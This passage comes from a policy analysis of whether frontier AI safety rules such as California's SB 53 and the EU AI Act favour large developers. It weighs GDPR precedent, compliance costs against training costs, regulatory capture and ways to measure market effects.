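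Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the missing apps. Google began a large clean-up of outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time, and more than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, saw no similar drop. The researchers accepted that the law might have made some apps unviable.

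Their objection is convincing for the apps that left but weaker for new ones. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by half on Apple's store, where Google's clean-up cannot have been the cause. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had developed an app but decided not to launch it. The GDPR therefore probably discouraged some new apps, though the study's headline figures may overstate how many. The study is weaker evidence about dominance, because an app that never appeared might have competed with a large company's product or with another small one.

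The GDPR is an imperfect guide to frontier AI rules because it applies to companies of every size, and even a single programmer with a free app had to deal with it. SB 53 and the European safety duties leave out almost all developers of that size, so they cannot cause the same wave of exits. The AI Act's ordinary duties are more comparable to the GDPR, since a company can incur them with a training run costing about €140,000.

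The GDPR gave websites a direct reason to share data with fewer vendors, but nothing in SB 53 or the Code gives a company a reason to buy from fewer AI developers. However, sellers of high-risk AI systems will need written agreements with their model suppliers, which may lead them to prefer a large developer that has its documents ready, as websites preferred Google under the GDPR.

### Compliance cost and training cost

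In its Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission estimated that training a model at the 10^25 threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and said that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

Compliance looks cheap by comparison. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated it at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. The figures are based on the European Parliament's draft, so they do not directly measure the cost of the final Act or the Code. The organisation was also arguing for stricter regulation. It described its assumptions as conservative, but could not check them against actual costs because nobody had yet complied with the rules.

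The result can be tested with the invented figure of €2 million a year for the full European safety duties. Suppose a company trains one model with systemic risk each year:

| Cost of the training run | Compliance as a share of it |
|---|---|
| €14 million | 14% |
| €140 million | 1.4% |
| €1 billion | 0.2% |

The percentage in the first row is far above The Future Society's range, partly because the table counts only the final training run. Including what a developer spends on staff, data and failed experiments would lower it. Still, compliance could be a noticeable expense for a company just above the European threshold, although it is a very small one at the frontier. A start-up that cannot raise €1 billion for computing would be unable to compete even if legislators abolished a requirement costing €2 million.

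The main barriers to entry therefore predate the rules and would remain without them. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues that the computing power needed to train leading general-purpose models excludes most organisations, and cites economists who also point to scarce high-quality data and competition for talented staff.

Compliance costs money, and testing can also delay a release. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes both the argument about delay and the claim that compliance costs are fatal to start-ups living on venture capital. The argument about delay has some merit. The Code suggests at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations. If a model stays competitive for six months, that is about 15% of its useful life, though a developer can do some of the testing while it finishes other work.

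Large and small developers lose the same 15% to delay, but small ones are less able to bear it. OpenAI can keep selling its previous model while it waits, whereas a start-up whose only model is delayed has nothing to sell. However, Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a developer that tests carefully risks losing customers to one that doesn't. A rule that makes both wait reduces that disadvantage, which would help a careful newcomer as much as a careful incumbent.

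### Who fears capture, and why

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or other interest group bends regulation to its own advantage. Start-up investors tend to fear that the largest AI companies will use safety rules to keep newcomers out. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology start-ups, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that some AI executives stood to profit from rules that would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

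CSIS recalls that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models that year, which gave critics some reason to worry. A licence is a much stronger barrier than a duty to publish documents, because a newcomer cannot sell anything until an official approves it. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires one for frontier models. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal comes closer, because it would let the government block a model that failed its tests. Established developers would find such a system easier, since they already have staff who deal with government evaluators. How much it would hurt newcomers depends on whether the tests apply only to models that already cost hundreds of millions of euros to train.

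Open-source advocates also worry about duties, such as monitoring and recall, that assume the developer controls every copy of its model. These duties resemble Salop and Scheffman's example of a product standard that excludes competitors and costs the dominant company almost nothing. How much they hurt open-weight developers will depend on whether the AI Office accepts the alternatives the Code suggests.

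Legal scholars have explained why AI regulation is vulnerable to capture more generally. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three features that increase the risk, all present in AI: rapid change, regulators who know less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few companies. Legislators who recognise that they lack expertise turn to the companies that have it, and those companies have a stake in the answer, so capture can happen without bribery.

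The article cites a broad definition of capture that covers company influence on government action "in any of its forms", so companies may want rules that are too weak as well as rules that are too strict for their competitors. The history of SB 53 fits a desire for weak rules much better. Legislators dropped duties that opponents disliked and raised the revenue threshold, whereas a company trying to burden smaller competitors would want a lower threshold.

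One piece of lobbying does fit the investors' fear. The trade associations objected to exempting small developers from SB 53, and if legislators had agreed, smaller companies would have had to comply too. But the experts whom Governor Newsom consulted shared the objection and had no obvious commercial reason to. A small company's model could be just as dangerous, so the objection may be right whatever the associations' motives.

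*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would be an attractive target for many groups, including lawyers, health-care providers and media companies whose income AI threatens. These groups might want rules that slow down all AI developers, including the largest. The paper also observes that large technology companies have often exploited existing regulation without seeking new barriers. If so, a company that opposes new rules may still benefit from regulation.

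Defenders of the frontier rules reply that the duties fall mainly on the largest companies, some of which fought them. Anthropic wants federal transparency rules to apply only to "established frontier developers" so that they don't burden start-ups, which suggests that it isn't trying to suppress them. But the exemption concedes less than it seems to, because few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model, and the rules would still bind Anthropic's large competitors.

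A rule can help a large company and still be worth having. Salop and Scheffman assessed a strategy's effect on consumers separately from whether it was profitable or hurt competitors. They accepted that consumers could gain even at a higher price if the strategy made the product more valuable to them. Their model leaves out people who never bought the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack. A rule that made xAI test its models as thoroughly as Anthropic does would raise xAI's costs relative to Anthropic's, but it might prevent serious harm. The rule would be harder to defend if the tests were expensive and did little to reduce risk.

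### Who decides what is safe enough

The largest developers' influence over safety standards depends more on their small number and their knowledge than on compliance costs. Governments keep consulting the same few companies because, as CSIS notes, hardly any others have the computing power and expertise to develop frontier models.

OpenAI has proposed a federal law that would make this influence more formal by having the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) develop tests with the companies it evaluates. *Beyond Monoliths* argues that competition gives such companies an incentive to test too little and under-report risks.

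The choice of evaluator also matters. The proposal relies on private assessors, but the Institute for Security and Technology estimates that there are only about five frontier laboratories and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent. If a private assessor's only customers were five laboratories that each paid the same amount, losing one would cut its revenue by 20%. The assessor would have a strong reason to avoid conclusions that its customers found unreasonable, even if none of them asked for a favourable result.

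Governments are slowly acquiring their own knowledge of AI testing. In 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. An agency that has tested five companies' models can notice when one company uses an unusually weak method. This should make it less dependent on any single developer, though the agreements are voluntary and a company could threaten to leave.

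Conformity may also make the companies easier to criticise. When frameworks cover the same subjects, outsiders can compare them line by line, as METR and SaferAI have done. A company that helped make capability thresholds normal practice will find it awkward to publish a framework without them, because outsiders would notice the omission.

The clearest evidence of entrenchment would be a regulator accepting a method because the leading developers used it, even though independent evaluators had shown it was inadequate. Much of this evidence would be confidential, so outsiders might not learn of it for years. Public evidence so far shows that the companies have many opportunities to influence the standard, but not that regulators have given up their own judgment.

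### The market since August 2025

The number of developers is the most obvious measure, but the available counts are poor. According to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. The three were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, all released before the European duties began. The list cannot be complete, since it includes no model from Anthropic, which wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the absence of newer models is more likely due to nondisclosure than to a lack of new entrants.

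Even a perfect count of exits would be hard to interpret with so few companies. Suppose there are 15 frontier developers and each has a 10% chance of leaving in a normal year. On average 1.5 would leave each year, but three or more would leave in about 18% of years by chance alone. A doubling of exits after a law took effect would therefore be only weak evidence about the law's effect.

A company that leaves the European Commission's list of signatories has not necessarily left the market, since it can withdraw from the Code and keep selling its model.

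Some developers have withheld models or limited access to them, mostly for reasons other than these rules. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, after the model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Neither SB 53 nor the Code required this restriction or the American export controls that followed in June. Meta excluded Europeans from its Llama 4 licence before the Code was final. There would be no public record if a developer privately decided not to release a model because of the Code.

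Another possible sign is the gap between open-weight and closed models, which can be measured as the number of months before an open-weight model matches the best closed model's score on a benchmark. If compliance were holding open-weight developers back, the gap should grow. But DeepSeek and Alibaba have published few of the documents the rules call for, so compliance can hardly have slowed them much.

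Other factors affect the gap at least as strongly. It could grow because American export controls limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, or because the closed laboratories spend more on computing. It could shrink because developers get better at training small models on large models' outputs. A shrinking gap would not prove the rules harmless, since it might have shrunk faster without them.

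Companies began preparing for the rules long before the Commission could enforce them, so there is no single date at which the rules' effect should appear. Most leading developers also sell in both Europe and California, which leaves few comparable companies outside the rules to serve as a control group.

The compute thresholds may eventually allow a better test of how much the rules burden developers. If the European safety duties are a serious burden, some companies will train models with slightly fewer than 10^25 operations to avoid them, and unusually many models should fall just below the threshold and few just above it. Outsiders would need reliable compute figures to check this. The AI Office can request these figures from most developers, because the technical documentation for general-purpose models must include the computing power used in training.
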